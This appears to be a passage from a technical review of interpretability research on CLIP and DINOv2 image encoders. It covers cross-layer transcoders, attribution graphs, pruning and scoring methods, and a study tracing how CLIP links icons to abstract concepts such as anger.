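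Replacing layers 7 to 11, which include those with the lowest explained variance, does not lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 with ViT-B/32. Starting the replacement at layer 3 lowers accuracy to 54.84%, and also replacing the first three layers, which the CLT reconstructs almost perfectly, lowers it to 51.12%. An early error passes through more attention layers and more replaced layers, so it has more chances to grow. A researcher therefore cannot tell from the explained variance at each layer whether the whole replacement model will work.

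### Why the class token is an easy test

When only the class token goes through the CLT, the patches still run through CLIP's original MLPs. The attention layers that bring the class token its information about the picture are also the originals. Most of the work of recognising the picture can therefore go on as before. (The patches do attend to the class token, so they may pick up some of its errors, but these evidently do little harm.)

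*Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fits a linear classifier to the tokens at each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14. It finds that the class token is less useful for recognising the picture than an ordinary patch token in the middle layers, and overtakes the patches only in the final layers. This suggests that much of the computation happens in the patch tokens.

There is also direct evidence that the class token's MLPs add little. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced each MLP's direct contribution to the final class token with its average over many images, which removed any information specific to the current image. The ImageNet accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 fell only from 70.2% to 67.0%. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) repeated the test with ViT-B/32 and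 found a drop from 65.6% to 64.5%.

If a constant does nearly as well as the real MLPs, we learn very little from a CLT that preserves accuracy on this test. The comparison is not exact, because both studies removed only the MLPs' direct contribution to the output. The MLPs also affect what the class token receives from later attention layers, and the CLT has to reproduce that effect too. A fair baseline would give the class token the average MLP output at every layer and run the rest of the network normally. Chatzoudis and colleagues have no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of the 61.74% is due to their features.

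The test with all tokens is more informative, and it is the relevant one for tracing an output to the patches. A graph that uses the CLT only at the class token would stop wherever attention brings in information from a patch, and it would not explain what the original MLPs computed at that patch.

### Equal accuracy with different labels

Two models can have the same accuracy and still label many pictures differently. In their supplement, Chatzoudis and colleagues count how often the replacement model and the original CLIP ViT-B/32 give different labels to CIFAR-100 pictures.

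| Tokens replaced | Layers | Change in accuracy (points) | Pictures with a different label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 11 | −0.04 | 5.4% |
| Class token | 7–11 | +0.01 | 9.5% |
| Class token | 0–11 | +0.07 | 10.4% |
| Patches | 10–11 | −0.13 | 2.5% |
| Patches | 7–11 | +0.05 | 15.0% |
| Patches | 0–11 | −11.1 | 35.2% |

Replacing the class token throughout changes the label of about one picture in ten but barely changes accuracy. CLIP already mislabels 38% of these pictures, so many of the changes may swap one wrong label for another. Among the rest, the replacement model corrects about as many mistakes as it introduces. The contrast is most striking in the row for patches in layers 7 to 11, where the CLT matches CLIP's accuracy exactly but changes the label of 15% of the pictures.

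An attribution graph explains a model's output for one image at a time. If the replacement model and CLIP label an image differently, the graph explains a label that CLIP never gave. Two models can have the same accuracy and still disagree on individual images, so a study that relies on a replacement model should also report how often its labels match CLIP's.

Some of the accuracy figures are higher than the original model's, which calls for the same caution as the SAEs that lowered CLIP's loss. With Abs-TopK on the patches from layer 8 onwards, ViT-B/32 reaches 63.53% on CIFAR-100, nearly two points more than CLIP. The CLT was trained on CIFAR-100 images, so it may have adapted CLIP slightly to them. Every CLT was also trained and tested on images from the same dataset, so the results may not hold for other kinds of image.

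### One transcoder per layer does about as well

A simpler option is to train an ordinary transcoder for each MLP layer, which Chatzoudis and colleagues did for ViT-B/32 with ReLU-TopK. When they replaced all layers for all tokens, the per-layer transcoders did slightly better than the CLT on all three datasets: 53.89% against 51.12% on CIFAR-100, 70.10% against 68.90% on ImageNet-100, and 39.54% against 39.12% on COCO. The CLT was slightly ahead when the replacement began at layer 7, with 62.08% against 61.10% on CIFAR-100, and also when only the class token went through the replacement layers. Each setting has a single result, with no estimate of the variation between training runs, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

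Even a tie is a poor result for the CLT, because at the same number of features per layer it has nearly four times as many weights as twelve separate transcoders, and at the last layer it can combine twelve times as many active features. In language models, by contrast, Ameisen and colleagues found that CLTs beat per-layer transcoders on every measure, including how often the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's. Their CLTs for the 18-layer model had between 300,000 and 10 million features, compared with about 147,000 here. Size may be part of the explanation, but nobody has yet trained a CLT that large on CLIP.

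Chatzoudis and colleagues continue with CLTs for a different reason. The triangular decoder separates each rebuilt output into contributions from different layers, which per-layer transcoders cannot do. It also lets features in one layer contribute directly to the MLP outputs of later layers, which the image encoder's own MLPs cannot do. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that a CLT can use these direct contributions to rewrite a multi-step computation as a sum of single steps.

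### Dividing the credit between layers

Write $c_{i\to j} = z_iW_{\mathrm{dec}}^{i\to j}$ for what the features at layer $i$ add to the rebuilt output at layer $j$. At a single token, the contribution score measures how far this vector points in the direction of the whole output:

$$\mathrm{score}_{i\to j} = \frac{c_{i\to j}\cdot\hat{y}_j}{\hat{y}_j\cdot\hat{y}_j}.$$

Chatzoudis and colleagues then average the score over tokens and pictures.

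Suppose two layers contribute the vectors (3, 1) and (1, −1). Their sum is (4, 0), with squared length 16, so their scores are 12/16 = 0.75 and 4/16 = 0.25. The scores for one target layer always add up to 1, but individual scores can be negative. If the contributions were (5, 1) and (−1, −1), the sum would be the same, but the scores would be 1.25 and −0.25 because the second contribution points partly in the opposite direction to the sum.

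For ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, most of the credit for each MLP output at a patch token goes to features from the same layer, and a little goes to neighbouring layers. The first layer keeps some credit at every depth, which Chatzoudis and colleagues read as a sign that edges and textures persist into later layers. At the class token, by contrast, the credit is spread over many layers, and several early layers score at least as high as the target layer.

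Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that this explains why the class token is easier to replace. An error at one layer does less harm if many layers contribute, whereas a patch token depends on its own layer being right. This may be part of the reason, but the class token's MLPs also contribute little, which would produce the same pattern of accuracy even if the contributions were not spread across layers.

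The scores also give limited information about CLIP itself. They divide up the CLT's reconstruction, not the original MLP output, so any part of that output the CLT fails to reconstruct gets no score. The target at the last layer is only what the last MLP adds to the class token. Chatzoudis and colleagues describe the scores as showing how the "final representation" comes together, but that representation also contains everything attention and the earlier MLPs have written to the residual stream.

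Some of the early layers' credit at the class token may also come from reproducing the part of the MLP output that is the same for every picture, which the score includes. The CLT's equations contain no constant term, so its features must supply this constant part too. Early class-token features are well suited to this because the class token has gathered little information by then and varies less between pictures. Repeating the calculation after subtracting the average output would show how much of the credit depends on the picture.

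### Removing the top layer and keeping the top four

To check the scores, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the last MLP's output. For each image, they ranked the source layers by score, then either removed the top layer's contribution or kept the top four contributions and set the other eight to zero. These are the accuracies for ViT-B/32 at the class token, in per cent.

| Pictures | Original | Full CLT output | Top layer removed | Only top four kept |
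|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 61.31 | 59.91 | 60.72 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.26 | 42.78 | 43.00 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.54 | 74.86 | 80.48 |

ImageNet-100 gives the clearest support. Removing one layer lowers accuracy by 5.7 points, while removing the eight lowest-ranked layers barely changes it. On COCO, neither change moves accuracy by more than half a point. On CIFAR-100, keeping four layers lowers accuracy by 0.6 points, and the KL divergence from CLIP's own label probabilities (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, where 0 means they are identical) rises from 0.010 to 0.058. This is close to the 0.070 from removing the top layer, so four layers are not enough to reproduce CLIP's behaviour on those pictures.

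The scores identify contributions that matter, at least on ImageNet-100, but the experiment lacks a comparison with layers chosen at random. A high score partly reflects the length of a contribution, and deleting any long vector from the output is likely to lower accuracy. If the top layer mainly supplies the constant part, deleting that layer would shift every picture's embedding in a similar way and could lower accuracy without removing any information about the picture.

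Chatzoudis and colleagues repeated the test for all tokens, with similar results, but this adds no evidence about patches. No attention layer follows the last MLP, and CLIP's embedding comes from the class token alone, so the last MLP's effect on patches cannot reach the output. In their supplement, replacing only the last layer's patch outputs leaves CIFAR-100 accuracy unchanged at 61.65%. The two versions of the test can differ only because averaging the scores over all tokens sometimes changes the ranking. The finding that patches rely on their own layer has therefore not been tested causally.

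The scores measure only how much each layer contributes as a whole. They might show that layer 4 contributed a fifth of an output, but not whether its features detected fur, water or a straight edge. For a hint of what the layers represent, Chatzoudis and colleagues took all the feature activations at one layer and searched for training pictures with the most similar activations. For the class token of a surfing picture, the search found pictures with similar colours and layout at early layers, similar arrangements of people and objects at middle layers, and other pictures of surfing at the last layers. The researchers did not name individual features or connect them into a graph.

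The CLT also leaves attention unchanged, which is a large omission for CLIP. Chatzoudis and colleagues leave adding it to future work. When *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* averages out the direct contributions of the attention layers in ViT-B/32, but not those of the MLPs, ImageNet accuracy falls from 65.6% to 0.18%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

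## How an attribution graph is calculated

A replacement model that labels an image differently from CLIP cannot explain CLIP's label. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each input so that it reproduces the original network exactly on that input. They call the corrected model a local replacement model and calculate their attribution graphs from it. The method works the same way for images as for text, with patches in place of word-pieces.

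### The local replacement model

The researcher first runs the original encoder once on the image and saves the output of every MLP layer, the features active at each token, and the weights that each attention head gives to the tokens. Each normalisation step subtracts a token's mean, which is a linear operation, and then divides by a measure of how spread out the token's values are, which is not linear. The researcher also saves this divisor.

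Transcoders then take the place of the MLP layers. At each layer $\ell$ and token $t$, the researcher adds back the vector that the transcoder failed to rebuild:

$$\varepsilon_{\ell,t} = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(x_{\ell,t}) - \mathrm{TC}_\ell(x_{\ell,t}).$$

Yang and colleagues compute this difference, $\varepsilon$, from the saved MLP outputs. Adding $\varepsilon$ to the transcoder's output gives the MLP's output, so the next layer receives the same input as in the original encoder. Errors therefore cannot build up from layer to layer the way they do in cascaded replacement.

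Each $\varepsilon$ becomes an error node. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace ends when it reaches one. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the model's refusal features.

The last step is to hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their saved values. This changes nothing for that image, but the graph does not explain why the class token attends to one patch more than another.

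The local replacement model matches the encoder by construction, so the match is not evidence that the transcoders work well. The model would match equally well if the transcoders always output zero, because the error nodes would make up the whole difference.

### Why an edge is an activation times a fixed weight

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is the source's activation $a_s$ multiplied by a weight:

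$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J_{s\to t}\, f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}.$$

Here $f_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(s)}$ is the direction that $s$ writes and $f_{\mathrm{enc}}^{(t)}$ is the direction that $t$ detects. The matrix $J_{s\to t}$ maps a vector written at $s$ to the vector that reaches $t$. The residual stream passes the vector on unchanged, while an attention head multiplies it by a learned matrix and by the head's attention weight for the two tokens it connects. $J_{s\to t}$ sums over all such routes, including those through several attention layers, and applies the saved divisors along the way. Every operation is linear once the attention weights and divisors are fixed.

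This holds despite the later MLP layers, because $J$ excludes any path through them. If $s$ affects $t$ through a third feature, the graph shows two edges, one from $s$ to the third feature and one from the third feature to $t$. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the edge weight is a sum with one term for each layer that $s$ writes to before $t$.

Without $J$, the weight is the product of the two directions and is the same for every input. Golimblevskaia and colleagues compare this version with the one that includes $J$, which depends on the input through its attention weights and divisors. A weight in an attribution graph therefore applies to only one image.

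The preactivation $h_t$, which is a feature's value before ReLU or TopK, is the sum of its incoming edges and a constant:

$$h_t = b_t + \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

*DifFRACT* collects constants such as the encoder and decoder biases in $b_t$ and leaves them out of the graph. If the feature is active, its activation equals $h_t$. With TopK, the feature must also be among those selected for the given image for this equality to hold, as Ding and colleagues specify for their CLIP and DINOv2 transcoders.

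*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of language models, explains that one backward pass from a node yields all its incoming edges, so there is no need to follow the routes one at a time. The pass gives a gradient at each earlier location, and the edge is that gradient multiplied by the vector the source node writes there. This vector is the activation times the decoder direction for a feature, and $\varepsilon$ for an error node.

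### A worked example

In a simple example, an image has two patches and each vector has two numbers. On patch 1, a "red" feature has activation 2 and writes in the direction (1, 0), and the transcoder leaves an error of (0.5, 0). On patch 2, a "round" feature has activation 1.5 and writes in the direction (0, 1). The class token attends to patch 1 with weight 0.6 and to patch 2 with weight 0.4. Attention otherwise leaves the vectors unchanged, the normalisation divisors are 1, and the original embeddings contribute nothing to the class token.

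A later feature at the class token detects the direction (1, 2) and has a bias of −0.2. Its incoming edges are in the last column.

| Source | Vector at its patch | Attention weight | Vector at the class token | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Red", patch 1 | (2, 0) | 0.6 | (1.2, 0) | 1.2 |
| Error, patch 1 | (0.5, 0) | 0.6 | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 |
| "Round", patch 2 | (0, 1.5) | 0.4 | (0, 0.6) | 1.2 |

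The edges add up to 2.7, and the bias lowers this to an activation of 2.5. The "round" feature is weaker than the "red" one and gets less attention, but its edge is just as large because the later feature is twice as sensitive to its direction.

The later feature writes in the direction (1, 1), so it adds (2.5, 2.5) to the class token. Suppose the target, the single number to be explained, is the class token's component along (0.6, 0.8). The feature then adds 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 3.5 to the target. Of this, "red" and "round" each contribute 1.68, the error contributes 0.42, and the bias subtracts 0.28. The error makes up 0.3/2.7, or 11%, of the feature's input.

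The class token's residual stream also keeps what the token received from the patches, and the target reads this directly. These direct edges are 0.72 from "red", 0.48 from "round" and 0.18 from the error, and adding them brings the target to 4.88.

The error points in the same direction as "red". This could be because the patch is redder than the feature's activation suggests, or because the encoder stores some other property in that direction, and the graph can't show which.

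### Why the graph is not exact for a changed image

Suppose someone edits the image so that the "red" feature is no longer active. According to the graph, the later feature's activation drops by 1.2, from 2.5 to 1.3. But the edit may also change the class token's attention weights. If they become 0.1 for patch 1 and 0.9 for patch 2, "round" contributes 2.7 and the error 0.05, and the later feature's activation is 2.55, slightly higher than before. The error vector would probably change too, since it depends on the patch's content.

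Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They measured this divergence on their 18-layer language model by making the same change to a feature in both the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the gap grew considerably over the following layers.

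They also removed features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. These changes agreed fairly well with the influence calculated from the graph, with a rank correlation of 0.72. However, they kept attention fixed in the original model during these tests, so the results leave out the kind of change in the example above. With attention fixed, an experiment is also almost certain to confirm a direct edge, because it repeats the same linear calculation. Tests of indirect effects, where one feature affects another through a third, are more informative.

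A graph can also miss part of the explanation for the unchanged image. Inactive features have an activation of zero, so all their outgoing edges are zero and the graph omits them. If the encoder classified the image as "boat" partly because something suppressed a "car" feature, the graph would not show that suppression unless the researcher added the feature.

### How many nodes an image produces

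The CLTs that Chatzoudis and colleagues trained on CLIP keep 128 features active per token at each of twelve layers. ViT-B/32 has 50 tokens, so a complete graph for one image would have 128 × 12 × 50 = 76,800 feature nodes. ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens, so its graph would have 302,592. Each graph would also have one error node per token at each layer, for a total of 600 for ViT-B/32 and 2,364 for ViT-B/16.

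Patch features in the last layer have no route to CLIP's output, and leaving them out reduces the totals to 70,528 and 277,504.

The number of possible edges is a bigger problem, because any feature may affect any feature in a later layer, at any token. A graph for ViT-B/32 can have up to 2.7 billion edges, and one for ViT-B/16 about 42 billion. Calculating them all would take one backward pass per node.

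Researchers therefore seldom calculate the whole graph. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits it to the 7,500 most influential features. *DifFRACT* traces an image generator with 1,024 image positions. It starts at the target, repeatedly expands the nodes that seem most influential so far, and stops after 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one H100 graphics processor. Even so, the graphs for image features have a median of 10,356 nodes.

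*DifFRACT* then merges nodes for the same feature at different positions and adds up their edges, which leaves about 900 to 1,000 nodes. Merging preserves the total but can hide cancellations. For example, a feature that contributes +3 at one patch and −3 at another ends up with an edge of zero. The merged node keeps a map of where the feature was active. Ding and colleagues, who allow 1,024 active features per token, average each feature's activation over the patches and keep only positive edges. Their circuits have 162 feature nodes on average, ranging from 16 to 643 for individual images.

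Averaging activations before applying the dictionary can increase the dictionary's error. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) averaged a language model's activations over a whole conversational turn to get smaller graphs. An SAE trained on single tokens had a normalised error of 0.162 on single tokens but 0.355 on the averages. They therefore trained a new SAE on the averages, which had an error of 0.097. If image patches behave similarly, a transcoder trained on single patches should be applied to each patch separately, before any averaging.

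### Pruning

Pruning removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the target. Ameisen and colleagues first replace every edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the worked example, the later feature's edges become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. With these numbers in a matrix $\hat{A}$, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

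$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I-\hat{A})^{-1} - I.$$

The first term covers direct edges, the second covers paths of two steps, and so on. The researchers rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for 80% of the total influence. They then score each remaining edge by its size and the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the highest-scoring edges until these account for 98% of the total score. This typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

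Ameisen and colleagues say they chose the two thresholds by hand. They show the effect of different node thresholds for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym. The completeness score, defined below, measures how much of the calculation the remaining graph accounts for.

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
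| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

A graph of 55 nodes is far easier to read than one of 236, but it leaves out noticeably more. *DifFRACT* applies the same two thresholds to its merged graphs, but pruning shrinks them much less, reducing nodes by a factor of about 2.4 and edges by a factor of about 10. This may be partly because merging has already removed most of the repetition and because *DifFRACT* never prunes error nodes.

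Influence depends on absolute values, so it can differ from the net effect. Two features that contribute +5 and −5 to the target cancel out, but both rank as highly influential. This helps identify features that work against each other, but it also means that a node's share of influence is not the share of the output it caused.

Software now automates most of this work. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski et al., 2025) is a library for finding such circuits, and *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) uses it to compute and prune the graphs from its own CLTs.

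### Scoring a graph by its error nodes

Since every local replacement model matches its network exactly, a measure of quality has to look at how much of the match depends on error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores, both based on the scaled edges from pruning. A path traced back from the target ends either at an embedding, where the image enters the network, or at an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence that comes from embeddings:

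$$\text{replacement} = \frac{I_{\mathrm{embeddings}}}{I_{\mathrm{embeddings}} + I_{\mathrm{errors}}}.$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node $n$ with incoming edges, let $u_n$ be the share of its input that comes directly from error nodes. The score averages the rest, giving more weight to nodes with more influence $I_n$ on the target (the target itself counts as 1):

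$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_n I_n\,(1-u_n)}{\sum_n I_n}.$$

In the worked example, if "red" and "round" get all their input from the embeddings of their patches, the replacement score is 0.88 and the completeness score is 0.96. The gap between the two scores grows as paths get longer. In a chain of five steps where errors supply 10% of the input at each step, completeness is 0.9, but the replacement score is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. When researchers score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors, which is why completeness falls in the table above.

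For one language-model prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness with a CLT (0.80) and with per-layer transcoders (0.78), but the CLT has a higher replacement score (0.61 versus 0.37). Its shorter paths probably explain much of the difference in replacement score. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. A CLT can therefore get a better replacement score by skipping steps that the original network takes, even if it reconstructs each layer no more accurately than per-layer transcoders do.

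The scores can also overstate the quality of the reconstruction. The CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained on two language models explain about 70–80% of the variance, but their graphs have replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. An error lowers the scores only if its direction affects later features or the target. A path that runs directly from an embedding to the target also counts as fully explained, even though it contains no features to interpret.

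Neither score is available for the CLIP circuits of Ding and colleagues, whose only nodes are transcoder features, the embedding and the target. Without error nodes, the circuits don't show how much of the output came from activity that the transcoders failed to reconstruct.

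## Tracing how CLIP recognises abstract ideas in icons

CLIP can match a drawing of a fire and a face to the word "angry", even though anger has no shape or colour of its own. Ding and colleagues used attribution graphs to find out how. They hypothesised that the encoder first detects concrete things, such as flames, and then uses them to recognise the abstract idea. Linguists call this kind of association metonymy, where one thing stands for another from the same situation, as "the crown" does for the monarchy.

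Most words in CLIP's training captions are concrete, so CLIP gets little direct training on abstract ideas. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) measures how much each word in a caption contributes to CLIP's match between the caption and a picture. Concrete words contribute more than abstract ones, even when the abstract ones are common in the training text.

### The icons and their descriptions

Icons suit this question because they have little background and rely on conventional symbols. Ding and colleagues chose 1,355 concepts that people rate as fairly abstract but easy to picture, such as "chemistry", which icons show as test tubes. They collected 269,610 icons, about 200 per concept. They set aside ten per concept for tracing and used the rest to label features.

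Some icons contain the target word itself, so CLIP could simply read the answer. Ding and colleagues therefore sorted the icons into three groups.

| Group | Content | Icons | Features per circuit (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual icon | Pictures without the target word | 261,949 | 149 |
| Mix | The target word together with other pictures | 3,926 | 176 |
| Visual text | Mainly the target word, written out | 3,735 | 162 |

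Text-recognition software found letters or digits in only 1.0% of the first group. For tracing, the researchers took 100 concepts from each group and ten icons per concept, for a total of 3,000 icons.

The language model GPT-5-nano listed ten words for what was visible in each reference icon, and the researchers combined these into one list per concept. The model then marked which words on the list applied to each icon and sorted them into four types: perceptual ("red", "circle"), object ("face"), abstract ("sadness") and textual (visible letters or words). In a check on 100 icons, people found that an average of 0.68 of the ten words listed for an icon were not visible in it, compared with 8.36 for randomly assigned lists.

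### More active features than dimensions

Ding and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the twelve MLP layers in both CLIP ViT-B/32 and DINOv2 Base. Each transcoder has 49,152 features and k = 1,024. They trained the transcoders on ImageNet pictures, so the icons also test whether the transcoders work on a different kind of picture.

On the icons, the sparse replacements work well, explaining 92.2% of the variance in CLIP's MLP outputs and 98.0% in DINOv2's. Replacing all twelve MLP layers lowers CLIP's accuracy only from 74.3% to 72.9%, and the modified encoder gives the same label as the original for 90.2% of the icons. The cross-layer transcoders of Chatzoudis and colleagues (k = 128) lowered the accuracy of an encoder of the same size by 4.0 to 11.5 percentage points, but on different images.

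The larger k probably explains much of the difference, but it also makes the transcoders much less sparse. An MLP output in this encoder is a vector of 768 numbers, so 768 independent directions are enough to represent any output exactly. The transcoder uses more than that, with 1,024 active features, and is sparse only in that its other 48,128 features are inactive.

Work on language models gives some reason to worry that 1,024 active features per patch is too many. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested SAEs on GPT-2 small, whose activations also have 768 dimensions. As k rose, removing a single feature affected fewer of the model's possible next words, which is desirable, but the trend reversed at k = 512. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an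 L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly, but one with an L0 of 18 mixed some of them together. So 1,024 could be too many despite the good reconstruction, though these results do not prove it, because nobody knows the right number for a patch in CLIP.

### Tracing credit back to the picture

Each trace for CLIP starts from the icon's similarity to the target concept. Because Ding and colleagues average activations over the patches, a feature with an activation of 4.9 on only one of the 49 patches looks the same as one with an activation of 0.1 on all of them. The averaging also obscures the role of attention. The edge formula in their appendix covers only direct contributions at the same token. They refer to the derivation by Dunefsky and colleagues for routes from the patches to the class token, which run through attention, but do not explain how it applies to features that have lost their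 positions through averaging.

To rank the features, they define a quantity called MassFlow. The target starts with a MassFlow of 1 and divides it among the features that feed it, in proportion to their edges. Each of those features divides its share in the same way, and so on back to the embedding:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t} \frac{A_{s\to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s'\to t}}\,\mathrm{MF}(t).$$

Both sums include positive edges only. Suppose the target "angry" receives 3 from a "fire" feature, 1 from a "face" feature and −2 from a "pink" feature. MassFlow ignores the negative edge, so "fire" gets 0.75 and "face" gets 0.25. If "fire" in turn receives 2 from "red" and 1 from "pointed", while "face" receives equal amounts from "red" and "round", the earlier features get these values:

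| Feature | Through "fire" | Through "face" | MassFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| "Pointed" | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Round" | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

The "pink" feature cancels half of the positive evidence for "angry" but does not appear in the circuit. The MassFlow of the five remaining features adds up to 2 because MassFlow counts the same credit once at each step of the path, so a total over many features is not a share of the output.

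### How the features get their names

To name a feature, Ding and colleagues first correlate its activation across a concept's reference icons with the presence or absence of each listed word. They then discard every word that GPT-5-nano did not mark as present in the icon they are tracing. The label is the highest-scoring words that remain, up to ten. A feature that responds to both red things and circles will therefore be labelled "red" on an icon without a circle.

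The mask is meant to handle features with several meanings, but it also makes the labels partly circular. For example, a feature that normally responds to fire might become active on an icon with an orange triangle. The word list for that icon doesn't include "fire", so the feature gets a label such as "orange" or "triangle". The circuit then looks sensible even if the encoder processed the triangle as a flame, so the mask hides the case that a researcher looking for mistakes would most want to see. GPT-5-nano also had the target concept when it described each icon, which may have biased its descriptions towards details that fit.

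Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that a good label should predict which inputs activate a unit and which do not, and that researchers should test it on data they did not use to create it. Ding and colleagues partly meet the second condition. They calculate the correlations on the reference icons and trace different icons, but the mask comes from the icon they want to explain. They could test the labels by using each feature's unmasked label to predict its activation on new icons, much as Chiaburu and colleagues did for SAE features.

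Some of the words may also be coincidental. Each feature is compared with a whole list of words, and with about 190 reference icons per concept, a correlation of 0.14 or more in either direction arises by chance about one time in twenty.

Ding and colleagues had people classify 375 concepts from the circuits as perceptual, object, abstract or textual. A majority agreed on the category for 319 of them, and GPT-5-nano's classifications matched 84.6% of these majority verdicts. This supports the classification of the words, but the participants never saw the features' activations, so it does not test whether a feature labelled "fire" responds to fire.

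### From colours to objects

Perceptual features hold the largest share of MassFlow at every depth in CLIP, while the shares of object, abstract and textual features grow gradually towards the later layers. DINOv2 shows broadly the same trend. These results give the hypothesis some support, but the progression is much less orderly than colours first, then a fire, then anger.

MassFlow is highest in layers 0–1 and 4–5 and drops sharply after layer 6. Ding and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the important routes form early, but part of the pattern may come from how they calculate MassFlow. If every feature drew equally on the embedding and on each earlier layer, a path traced backwards from the target would pass through the first layer half of the time, the sixth layer one time in seven and the last layer one time in thirteen. Early layers would have the most MassFlow even though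 no layer mattered more than another. This does not explain the second peak, in layers 4–5, which may be a real property of CLIP.

Ding and colleagues also looked at whole paths, keeping those that carry the top 90% of MassFlow. Only 2,308 of the 3,000 icons had such a path. Those icons had 199,140 such paths in total, averaging 3.86 features per path. One path to "merry" passes through a feature labelled "snowflake, white".

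The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group the paths by how the four types change along each path. Some groups consist almost entirely of perceptual features, and in others objects are prominent throughout. The researchers had to choose the number of groups in advance, and no number fitted clearly better than the rest. The 20 groups they chose for each set of icons therefore divide up a continuous range and are probably not distinct mechanisms.

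Ding and colleagues also used BERT, a language model, to measure how similar each feature's label is to the target word. If CLIP moved steadily from the concrete to the abstract, the similarity should rise along the path. It does on some paths, but on others it stays flat, peaks early, or falls and then recovers. They rescaled the scores on each path to the same average and spread before comparing paths, so the curves show the shape of the change but not its size.

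### The route for written words

Icons that consist mainly of the target word produce a different kind of path, which starts with perceptual features and ends with strongly textual ones. In one example for "bang", the labels run from "black, stroke" through "cartoon, bright" to "font". These paths cluster well away from the others. CLIP's ability to read also makes typographic attacks possible.

The labelling method could produce some of this by itself. When an icon shows little except the word "SELL", the list of visible words is mostly terms like "font" and "letters", so the mask leaves few other names for any active feature. DINOv2, which did not learn from captions, has much weaker textual paths for the same icons, with labels from the same word lists. The mask therefore can't fully explain CLIP's result, although the comparison is imperfect because DINOv2 has no text encoder and needs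 a specially constructed target.

### Whether the links are metonymic

Ding and colleagues asked people to judge 300 links between a target and a concept with high MassFlow, such as "fire" and "angry". Participants chose from plain descriptions of the possible relations and did not see the word "metonymy". For comparison, they also judged 75 links in which the concept was paired with the wrong target.

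Among the real links with a majority verdict, 45.6% were metonymic. In another 21.3% the concept named the target directly, and in 7.7% it represented the target by convention or comparison. Altogether, 74.6% of the real links had a specific relation to the target, compared with 22.9% of the mismatched links.

This is good evidence that the words in the circuits fit their targets, but weak evidence about what CLIP does. An icon designer who wants to express anger draws things that suggest anger. The mask then limits the labels to things GPT-5-nano marked as present in the drawing. Words picked at random from the same icon's list might therefore have scored almost as well as those with high MassFlow. A better control would have kept the icon and target the same and used concepts with low MassFlow.

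Ding and colleagues also tested whether the links simply reflect which words occur together in captions. For each target, they compared the MassFlow of the concepts in its circuits with how strongly the words for those concepts are associated with the target in the captions of CLIP's training data. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.066 to 0.075, depending on how many concepts and images they used. With 100 concepts, none of the correlations were significant after correction for multiple tests.

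They conclude that the circuits are not a simple by-product of caption statistics. That may be right, but errors in the labels or in MassFlow would also weaken the correlation. CLIP also learns from pictures paired with captions. If many pictures of flames had captions that said "angry" and never mentioned fire, CLIP could learn the link directly from those pairs, and counting words in the captions would not reveal it.

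### Adding noise to the circuit

The evidence so far is correlational or depends on the graph's own arithmetic. To test whether the circuits affect CLIP's answers, Ding and colleagues added random noise to the circuit features' contributions to the residual stream. They selected these features by starting with the paths that carry the most flow and adding more paths until the features reached a chosen level of MassFlow. They measured the damage by the rise in negative log-likelihood, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. A rise of 2 means the probability fell by a factor of about 7.4.

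At the strongest noise setting, the rise was about 1.45 for the smallest selection of features and 3.40 for the largest. Adding the same noise to an equal number of randomly chosen features outside the circuit never raised it by more than 0.0058, so the rise for the largest selection was almost 600 times as large.

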